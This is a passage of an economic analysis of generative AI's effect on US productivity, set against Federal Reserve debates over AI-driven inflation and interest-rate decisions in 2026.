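Experiments on individual tasks often find large gains. In one that Imas describes, 5,172 customer support agents resolved 14 to 15 percent more problems per hour with an AI assistant, and the least experienced resolved 30 to 35 percent more. In three trials with nearly 5,000 programmers, those with an AI tool completed 26 percent more code changes, although a smaller share of their attempts to build working software succeeded. But in a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI on projects they knew well, and afterward believed it had made them 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time they save.

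To get from tasks to the nation, multiply:

hours saved = share of workers who use AI × share of their hours that AI affects × time saved in those hours

About 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. The other numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Workers who use AI | Share of their hours affected | Time saved in those hours | Share of all hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
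| Light use | 41 percent | 5 percent | 25 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Moderate use | 41 percent | 10 percent | 25 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Heavy use | 41 percent | 20 percent | 40 percent | 3.3 percent |
| A few very heavy users | 3 percent | 80 percent | 50 percent | 1.2 percent |

A 25 percent gain on a task shrinks to 1 percent nationally because most people don't use AI, and users rely on it for only a small part of their work. Estimates from surveys are similar. Bick, Blandin and Deming found in 2024 that users reported saving 5 to 6 percent of their working hours, or about 1.4 percent averaged over all workers. St. Louis Fed economists used such reports to estimate in 2025 that generative AI had raised labor productivity by up to 1.1 to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's release.

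Whether that gain is small depends on the comparison. A gain of 1 percent over three years is a third of a percentage point a year. That is about an eighth of total productivity growth of 2.5 percent, but a third of the acceleration from 1.5 to 2.5 percent. Carollo and colleagues could be right that AI's effect on productivity growth is small even if AI is one of the main reasons growth has risen.

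Other researchers put the effect far lower. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would add about 0.01 percentage point to TFP growth in 2025.

The last row of the table shows why light average use is an imperfect guide to the total hours saved. If 3 percent of workers hand most of their work to AI agents and get it done in half the time, the country saves more hours than in the moderate case, even though the other 97 percent save none. Programmers at AI labs may already work this way.

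### What the multiplication leaves out

Saved time raises output only if workers use it productively. An employee who finishes a report an hour early may write another one or may go home. If half the saved hours produce nothing, output rises by 0.5 percent in the moderate case instead of 1 percent.

Evidence from Denmark hints at this. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 19 percent of workers at workplaces that supplied chatbots and training reported saving more than an hour a day. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, earnings, wages and recorded hours had not changed, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. They did not observe output, so workers may have produced more in the same hours for the same pay.

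Work that AI does not speed up, such as reviewing code, can also limit productivity gains. If coding takes a quarter of the week and AI halves that time, the week's work shrinks by an eighth. If reviewers can't keep up with the additional code, even that gain disappears.

Musalem describes a similar problem for whole industries, which economists call the Baumol effect. Suppose 20 workers write software and 80 care for patients, and each produces $1 of output. AI doubles what a software worker can produce, but customers want only 20 percent more software. Twelve workers can now supply it, so the other eight move into care. At the original prices, total output rises from $100 to $112. It would have risen to $120 if customers had wanted twice as much software. The next doubling of software productivity will affect 12 workers instead of 20.

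Other omissions make the estimate too low. The multiplication counts only existing tasks done faster, so it misses work that nobody would have done without AI. Reimers and Waldfogel studied book publishing, where the number of new titles tripled between 2022 and 2025. Average quality fell, but because readers can choose the good books, the researchers estimate that the benefit to readers could eventually rise by 25 to 50 percent. Very little of that benefit would appear in GDP, which counts what readers pay for books rather than how much they enjoy them.

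### What company executives report

Baslandze and colleagues asked nearly 750 corporate financial executives about AI's effect on their firms. According to Imas's account of the survey, AI raised revenue per worker in 2025 by about 0.8 percent in finance and high-skill services, and by about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives expected the gains to roughly double in 2026.

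They also perceived productivity gains much larger than their revenue implied. The researchers think this gap is mostly due to delay. For example, a company may design a product faster this year but not sell it until next year. Overconfidence of the kind METR found among programmers could also produce the gap, and one year of survey data isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Taken at face value, gains of 0.4 to 0.8 percent in a single year would be between a sixth and a third of the growth in US labor productivity in 2025, which is more than "small" suggests. But revenue is a questionable measure of productivity here, because the gains came mainly from new products and from reaching customers better. If a retailer uses AI to win $1 million of sales from a competitor, its revenue per worker rises and the competitor's falls, but the country produces no more than before. In a survey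 about AI's effect on each firm, the retailer will report its gain, but the competitor may not attribute its loss to AI.

If AI's contribution to productivity growth had doubled in 2026 as expected, it would have added another 0.4 to 0.8 percentage point to that growth. National productivity rose by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter, about the same as the 2.5 percent in 2025. Either AI's contribution has not doubled, or other contributions to growth have weakened by a similar amount.

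In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 80 percent of firms reported that AI had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. This is consistent with the positive average in the other survey, since gains at a fifth of firms are enough to produce one. Executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

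Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues found a larger effect in a study of more than 12,000 European firms. They estimated that adopting AI raised labor productivity by 4 percent, with bigger gains at firms that spent more on training. Productive firms may be quicker to adopt AI, so the researchers matched European firms with similar American ones to isolate AI's effect. Their data run from 2019 to 2024, so much of what they measured was the effect of older kinds of AI.

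### The information sector

If AI is raising productivity, the gains should be largest in the industries that use it most. The information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, has the highest adoption rate. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), output per worker in the sector rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent for the whole economy.

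Productivity in this sector was growing quickly long before generative AI, averaging 7.7 percent a year since 2010, so about 6 percentage points of its recent growth are unusual. The sector has 1.8 percent of the country's jobs, but its effect on national growth depends on its share of output, which is larger. If that share is 6 percent, the extra growth adds about 0.36 percentage point to national productivity growth, or more than a third of the acceleration since the 2010s.

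That is the most suggestive industry figure so far, but it does not show that AI has made the sector's workers more efficient. The sector includes data centers, which produce a lot with few employees because they contain so much equipment. Some of the increase probably comes from the building boom, with a lag of a few quarters. Distinguishing that effect from any efficiency gains due to AI would require separate figures for software publishers and data centers, including the capital each uses.

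In manufacturing, by contrast, output per hour fell by 0.1 percent over the year to the third quarter and has grown by only 0.3 percent a year since 2019. Few manufacturers use AI in production, so this is consistent with AI explaining the difference between industries, but manufacturing productivity was just as stagnant between 2007 and 2019, when there was no generative AI.

### The case that the gains are already visible

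In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that AI's effect had finally appeared in national data. He cited new figures that lowered estimated US payroll growth by about 403,000 jobs, while GDP grew at a 3.7 percent rate in the last quarter of 2025 (quoted in Carrigan, 2026, *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it's slightly terrifying*). More output from fewer workers means higher productivity. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and suggested that firms were moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it.

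The argument persuaded some skeptics. Furman, who had doubted that AI was showing up in the aggregate data, agreed in March that it might be contributing, citing the revised figures and the growing number of studies of individual businesses. Productivity was then 2.2 percent above the level the Congressional Budget Office had forecast just before the pandemic. Imas also changed position that month and now sees signs of AI in the national figures.

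The case that AI has raised productivity is strong because several kinds of evidence agree. Experiments find gains on tasks, executives report gains at their firms, the industry that uses AI most is outpacing others, and national growth has risen. Recent data strengthen the case. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, nonfarm business output rose 2.6 percent while hours worked rose only 0.2 percent.

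The national evidence is the weakest part of the case. Productivity growth means that output grows faster than hours, so that pattern does not show that AI was the cause. The payroll revision was also small. Removing 403,000 jobs from about 160 million lowers employment by 0.25 percent, which adds about a quarter of a point to productivity growth, while Brynjolfsson's estimate of that growth was 1.3 points above the earlier average.

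Productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 was also low, at 1.6 percent by Musalem's figure. If hours barely grew, as the payroll revision suggests, output must have grown by much less than 3.7 percent.

The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* raises another objection, that spending on AI infrastructure may explain the GDP growth. That alone would not explain higher productivity, because spending that raises output and hours in the same proportion leaves productivity unchanged. But the spending could raise productivity if busy firms get more out of the staff and equipment they already have, which is the utilization effect the San Francisco Fed tries to remove. The article also notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm.

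Torsten Slok of Apollo said at the time that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (Fortune, 2026), echoing the economist Robert Solow's 1987 complaint about computers. The computer boom did appear in the statistics in the 1990s, and San Francisco Fed researchers quoted by Bove (2026) think an AI boom could likewise become clear "only in retrospect". Judging from the evidence on tasks and firms, AI has probably raised productivity somewhat, but the TFP figures make a large gain unlikely, at least through 2025.

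### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

How long the gains last matters more than whether they are visible yet. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne, Kane and Soto compare generative AI with three inventions. The light bulb brought a one-time gain, which was complete once every workplace had light bulbs. The electric dynamo kept leading to new machines and new ways to organize a factory, so it added to growth for decades. Many of the microscope's benefits came through the discoveries it helped scientists make.

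The effect on growth depends on which of these technologies AI resembles. In a hypothetical example, productivity grows by 1.5 percent a year without AI. If AI is like a light bulb, growth rises to 2 percent for ten years and then returns to 1.5 percent. If it is like a dynamo, growth stays at 2 percent for thirty years. If it is like a microscope, it adds only 0.1 percentage point a year to growth in the first decade, while researchers learn to use it, then 0.5 point in the second and 1 point in the third.

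| AI resembles | Extra output per hour after 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| A light bulb | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| A dynamo | 5 percent | 16 percent |
| A microscope | 1 percent | 17 percent |

Even if Brynjolfsson is right that productivity gains from AI are visible, that does not show they will continue. Productivity statistics from a technology's first ten years cannot distinguish one that gives a one-time boost, like the light bulb, from one that keeps leading to further innovations, like the dynamo. A technology that mainly improves research, like the microscope, would look disappointing over the same period.

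Baily and colleagues find the case that generative AI is a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, "compelling". They also see signs that it is a tool for invention, like the microscope, in the growing number of patents and company research plans that mention AI. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Federal Reserve economists aren't sold that AI will actually make workers more productive* that Baily and colleagues expect a noteworthy gain in the level of productivity, but think a wide range of estimates for its size and speed is plausible. The main obstacle they identified was diffusion. In 2025, they found few examples of firms using generative AI profitably on a large scale.

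The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. These statements are weak evidence of how much AI has raised productivity, because investors reward companies that seem to be ahead in AI.

Federal Reserve Vice Chair Philip Jefferson addressed the question in *New technology, old questions* (2026), a speech at the University of California, San Diego, on November 13, the day after the staff paper appeared. According to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026), he said that AI could raise the economy's productive capacity "substantially but gradually", but that the size and timing of the gains were uncertain. He also said that demand from AI investment was already straining resources and pushing up prices. Six days later, he again placed the productivity gains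 in the future and gave no timeline, Schneider (2026) reports in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*. A substantial but gradual rise in capacity would be consistent with either a technology like the light bulb, if it spread slowly, or one like the dynamo.

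## How the paper was received and what it means for interest rates

The staff paper drew little public comment in the weeks after its release, but its findings are relevant to a disagreement among Federal Reserve officials about how AI affects inflation. If AI raises spending now and productive capacity only later, it adds to inflation first, which is a reason for higher interest rates. If it raises capacity soon, the economy can grow faster without more inflation. The paper's evidence fits the first account so far, but does not show which one will hold in the future.

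### Reactions to the paper

James Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying*, called it "no surprise" that the economists found little or no role for AI in the recent productivity upturn. Pethokoukis, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, expects productivity gains from AI and thinks businesses will be eager to report them when they come.

The financial news service Zhitong Caijing mentioned the gap between boom and payoff in the headline of its Chinese report, which 金融界 carried. The report concluded that AI has lifted the American economy mainly through construction and purchases of chips and equipment, and that broad efficiency gains are still unproven.

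The response was otherwise modest. On November 28, Targeted News Service reprinted the abstract in a notice. A quiet reception is normal for a staff review of existing evidence, especially one whose main conclusions resembled those of the July staff note.

### Demand first, supply later

The Federal Open Market Committee, the Fed's rate-setting body, raised its main interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point in September 2026 and held it at 3.75 to 4 percent in October. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so households and firms spend less and sellers have less room to raise prices.

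Suppose AI investment and rising share prices push spending growth to 3 percent a year, while the economy's capacity grows by 2 percent. Buyers compete for too few goods and workers, and inflation rises. If AI also raises capacity growth to 3 percent, the same spending causes no extra inflation, and the committee has no need to slow it.

Alisdair McKay, a Minneapolis Fed economist whom Horwich interviewed, thinks AI has so far raised demand more than capacity. McKay also doubts that the early productivity gains will make data centers easier to build. A program that drafts legal letters doesn't relieve a shortage of memory chips or electricians, so AI could make office work more efficient while prices in the building boom kept rising.

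Optimists point to the 1990s, when Fed chair Alan Greenspan judged that the internet boom would let the economy grow faster without more inflation and used that argument to keep rates down, according to Gulf Times. But Greenspan could wait for proof with little risk because inflation was around 2 percent or lower. Inflation has now exceeded the Fed's 2 percent goal for more than five and a half years. Ken Kuttner, a former Fed economist, says in Marketplace's *The AI boom created an inflation problem. What's the Fed to do?* (2026) that the Fed's decision would be much easier if inflation were not already so high.

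### How AI can raise the natural interest rate

Heavy investment also changes how much a given interest rate restrains the economy. The natural rate of interest is the rate, after subtracting inflation, at which spending matches what the economy can produce. If companies want to borrow far more for data centers and people save no more than before, the natural rate rises. The policy rate that neither stimulates nor restrains spending is:

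neutral policy rate = natural rate + expected inflation

If the natural rate is 1 percent and people expect 2 percent inflation, the neutral policy rate is 3 percent. October's range, with a midpoint of 3.875 percent, would restrain spending. If AI investment raised the natural rate to 2 percent, the neutral rate would be 4 percent, and the same range would slightly stimulate spending.

Lasting productivity growth pushes the natural rate in the same direction. In a simple textbook model:

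natural rate = impatience + s × growth in consumption per person

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and s measures how much they dislike uneven spending over time. People who expect to be richer want to save less today, so interest rates must be higher to persuade them to save. With s equal to 1, an extra half a percentage point of annual growth raises the natural rate by half a percentage point.

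A productivity boom therefore won't necessarily make borrowing cheap. Jefferson said in the November 13 speech that permanently faster productivity growth could raise interest rates by making firms want to invest more (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). If expected inflation fell by 1 percentage point and the natural rate rose by the same amount, the neutral policy rate would not change.

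The effect on the natural rate looked limited as of August. Horwich reports that capital spending by the five largest data center investors could approach $1 trillion by 2027, compared with total private investment of about $5.5 trillion. Yet private investment had stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because housing and, to a lesser extent, other construction had weakened. Business investment has accelerated since August, so that weakness may now offset less of the boom.

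Cristina Arellano, also of the Minneapolis Fed, adds that technology makes up about 15 percent of US output but only 7 percent of consumption. If technology output and technology consumption each grew 5 percentage points faster, total output growth would rise by 0.75 percentage point but total consumption growth by only 0.35. In the textbook model, the natural rate depends on consumption growth rather than output growth.

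Bond markets offer some evidence that AI borrowing is already pushing rates up. Yields on two- to ten-year US government bonds rose by about 0.35 percentage point in the weeks before the September meeting, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). Market commentators attributed the increase partly to competition for capital from AI companies' heavy borrowing, and also to geopolitics and a Treasury program to buy back bonds. Stronger economic data and expectations of a rate rise also contributed.

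Nobody can observe the natural rate of interest directly, and AI makes it harder to estimate. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* argues that the larger AI's eventual effect, the less reliable the usual estimates of the natural rate, potential output and normal unemployment will be during the transition. It recommends that the committee treat policy as risk management, since mistaking a spending boom for a rise in capacity would worsen inflation and the opposite mistake would put people out of work needlessly.

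### Warsh's case for lower inflation

Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, has been the most prominent official to argue that AI will reduce inflation. Before his appointment, he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force", as Gulf Times reported. If Warsh is right and the gains come soon, the committee could allow faster growth and perhaps lower rates.

The paper's evidence suggests that this view does not describe 2026 so far. Carollo and colleagues find that AI has pushed prices up and has had little effect on productivity. They do not reject Warsh's forecast, however, because they too expect large productivity gains eventually and accept that these could ease inflation.

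Warsh himself has become more tentative. In August, at the annual central bankers' conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, he asked whether and when AI would cause a sustained rise in productivity (Irwin, 2026, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*).

### Cook's two speeches

Governor Lisa Cook shares Warsh's optimism about productivity but expects AI to raise inflation first. In May, Cook (2026) warned in *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* that AI investment could add another price shock to those from tariffs and the war in Iran. She favored holding rates steady because she expected inflation to resume its decline, but said she was prepared to raise them if it did not fall in time. Inflation was still 3.4 percent in August, and in September she joined a unanimous vote for the quarter-point increase, according to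 Saphir (2026) in *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk*.

In a speech on September 28, Cook predicted "modest disinflation within the next few years" from productivity gains, too late to offset the price pressure building in 2026. Chips, computers and software have become more expensive partly because spending has shifted toward AI. She expects those increases to ease as supply catches up and thinks raising rates to fight them could be a mistake. She is more worried about data centers competing with the rest of the economy for construction workers and energy, because higher wages for electricians also raise the cost of building houses and hospitals.

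The paper solidly supports the first half of this argument, as its findings on memory chips and electronics fit Cook's account of narrow price pressure. It offers much less evidence on the wider spread of costs. Cook's evidence for that in May was faster wage growth in specialized construction trades and increases of about 5 percent over a year in both electricity and water prices.

Cook's May speech drew on earlier work by two of the paper's authors, Garcia Molina and Nichols. Cook cited a project-level study they helped write, along with its updated data, for the figure of more than $1.5 trillion in announced data center plans. Both of Cook's speeches and the October rate meeting came before the paper was published in November.

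### The October minutes and Goolsbee's warning

By late October, worry about AI and prices had spread across the committee. Lichtenberg's *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* (2026) quotes the minutes, which report that "almost all" officials thought further rate increases would probably be appropriate. "Many" observed that the AI buildout was raising the prices of technology-related consumer goods, and several thought the pressure was spreading beyond the industries that data center construction directly affects. ActionForex's *Fed Minutes Signal More Rate Hikes as AI Fuels Inflation* (2026) adds that officials saw risks to financial stability in rapid borrowing and opaque financing.

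The "vast majority" of officials said high energy prices were feeding inflation, a larger share than the "many" who mentioned AI. Estimates of AI's effect on prices are consistent with energy mattering more. In mid-2026 AI was adding about 0.15 to a little over 0.2 percentage point to inflation, while headline inflation in October was 1.8 points above the goal. Even if AI's contribution had doubled by then, inflation without it would have been about 3.4 percent, and the committee would still have had a reason to raise rates.

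Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed went further on November 19, CBS News reports. He called inflation "borderline disturbingly high" and said the AI boom was contributing to a possible overheating of the economy. Overheating would raise the prices of many things besides electronics, including services.

The paper neither confirms nor refutes that claim. Its main price figures end in March 2026 and mostly concern electronics and software, while Goolsbee was talking about services in the autumn. But its investment projection suggests that the pressure could last, since spending on data centers rises until the end of 2027 in the neutral scenario.

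### The San Francisco forum

Warsh has set up five task forces to rethink how the Fed works, one of them on productivity and jobs. Its members are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who is on leave to work with Anthropic. Microsoft and Anthropic sell AI, and Andreessen invests in technology companies. The Federal Reserve Board and the San Francisco Fed hosted the task force's conference in San Francisco on November 16, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026).

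Warsh opened it with three possible paths for the economy, which he presented as illustrations rather than forecasts, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). In the best case, productivity rises, workers and investors both benefit, and the country stays close to full employment. In another, growth is just as strong by historical standards, but automation leaves more people unemployed. In the worst case, AI investments disappoint, share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises more.

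The appropriate interest rate depends on which of these paths the economy takes. Fast growth at full employment could justify higher rates if investment raised the natural rate, while a stock market slump would warrant cuts. Rugaber reports that Warsh spent more time on the dangers of AI than in earlier speeches but did not mention its effect on inflation.

*Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that Andreessen, one of the leaders of Warsh's task force, argued that AI's economic effects will disappoint both utopians and pessimists. In his view, technology and media can change quickly, but regulation and weak competition hold back health care, education and housing. If AI raised productivity growth from 2 to 4 percent in industries that make up a quarter of the economy, and changed nothing elsewhere, national productivity growth would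 rise by only half a percentage point. AI would also do little to lower prices in the industries Andreessen considers slow, which account for some of households' biggest expenses. He therefore doubts that AI will bring the broad gains Warsh hopes for.

Several executives described large gains:

- Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, said AI had made its engineers five times more productive and cut the cost of new features by 80 percent. The two figures amount to a single claim, because an engineer who does five times as much work per hour does each piece for a fifth of the cost.
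- Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe said the number of new businesses launching on its platform each week had doubled in a year.
- Erik Wexler, who runs the health system Providence, said AI transcription saved some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day.

Wexler's example suggests that health care may be less resistant to change than Andreessen thinks. However, none of the three figures measures output across the economy. Levchin's fivefold gain is also far above the 26 percent gain in the earlier programmer trials, which tested older tools.

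Warsh has asked the task forces for recommendations by the end of the year, but has said that some may be late.

### Whether higher rates can slow AI spending

Randy Kroszner, a former Fed governor, told Marketplace that rates half a percentage point higher would probably not slow AI investment, because companies are so excited about the technology. A company that expects a data center to earn 15 percent a year will build it whether borrowing costs 6 percent or 6.5 percent. But a family considering a $400,000, 30-year mortgage would pay about $133 more a month at 7 percent than at 6.5 percent, and might decide not to buy.

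Lichtenberg reports that Paul Donovan of the bank UBS thinks the Fed could offset AI demand and high oil prices only by bringing the rest of the economy close to recession. This would mainly hurt small businesses and people with mortgages, car loans or credit card debt.

This argument probably underestimates the Fed's influence somewhat. The largest technology companies now borrow heavily for data centers, and smaller developers depend even more on loans. Higher rates also tend to lower share prices, which would weaken the consumer spending that AI stocks have supported.

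Voters may slow the building boom too. In the November midterm elections, measures restricting data centers passed in 44 places, according to a count by Redbud Consulting that Lichtenberg cites. Fewer data centers would reduce demand for chips and electricians without raising mortgage payments. But they would also reduce growth and leave less computing capacity for the productivity gains that Warsh and Cook expect.

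### The December decision

The committee next meets on December 8 and 9. By November 18, traders saw about a 96 percent chance of a quarter-point increase and put the remaining odds on a half-point increase. Governor Christopher Waller leaned toward the smaller increase but said the committee should consider the larger one if inflation was high. A quarter-point increase would raise the target range to 4 to 4.25 percent.

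Both sides can find support in the latest data. Productivity jumped in the third quarter, as one would expect if Warsh is right, although one quarter proves little. But inflation rose again in October. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Marketplace that AI would probably keep adding to inflation for another 12 to 24 months, which would strengthen the case for more rate increases in 2027.
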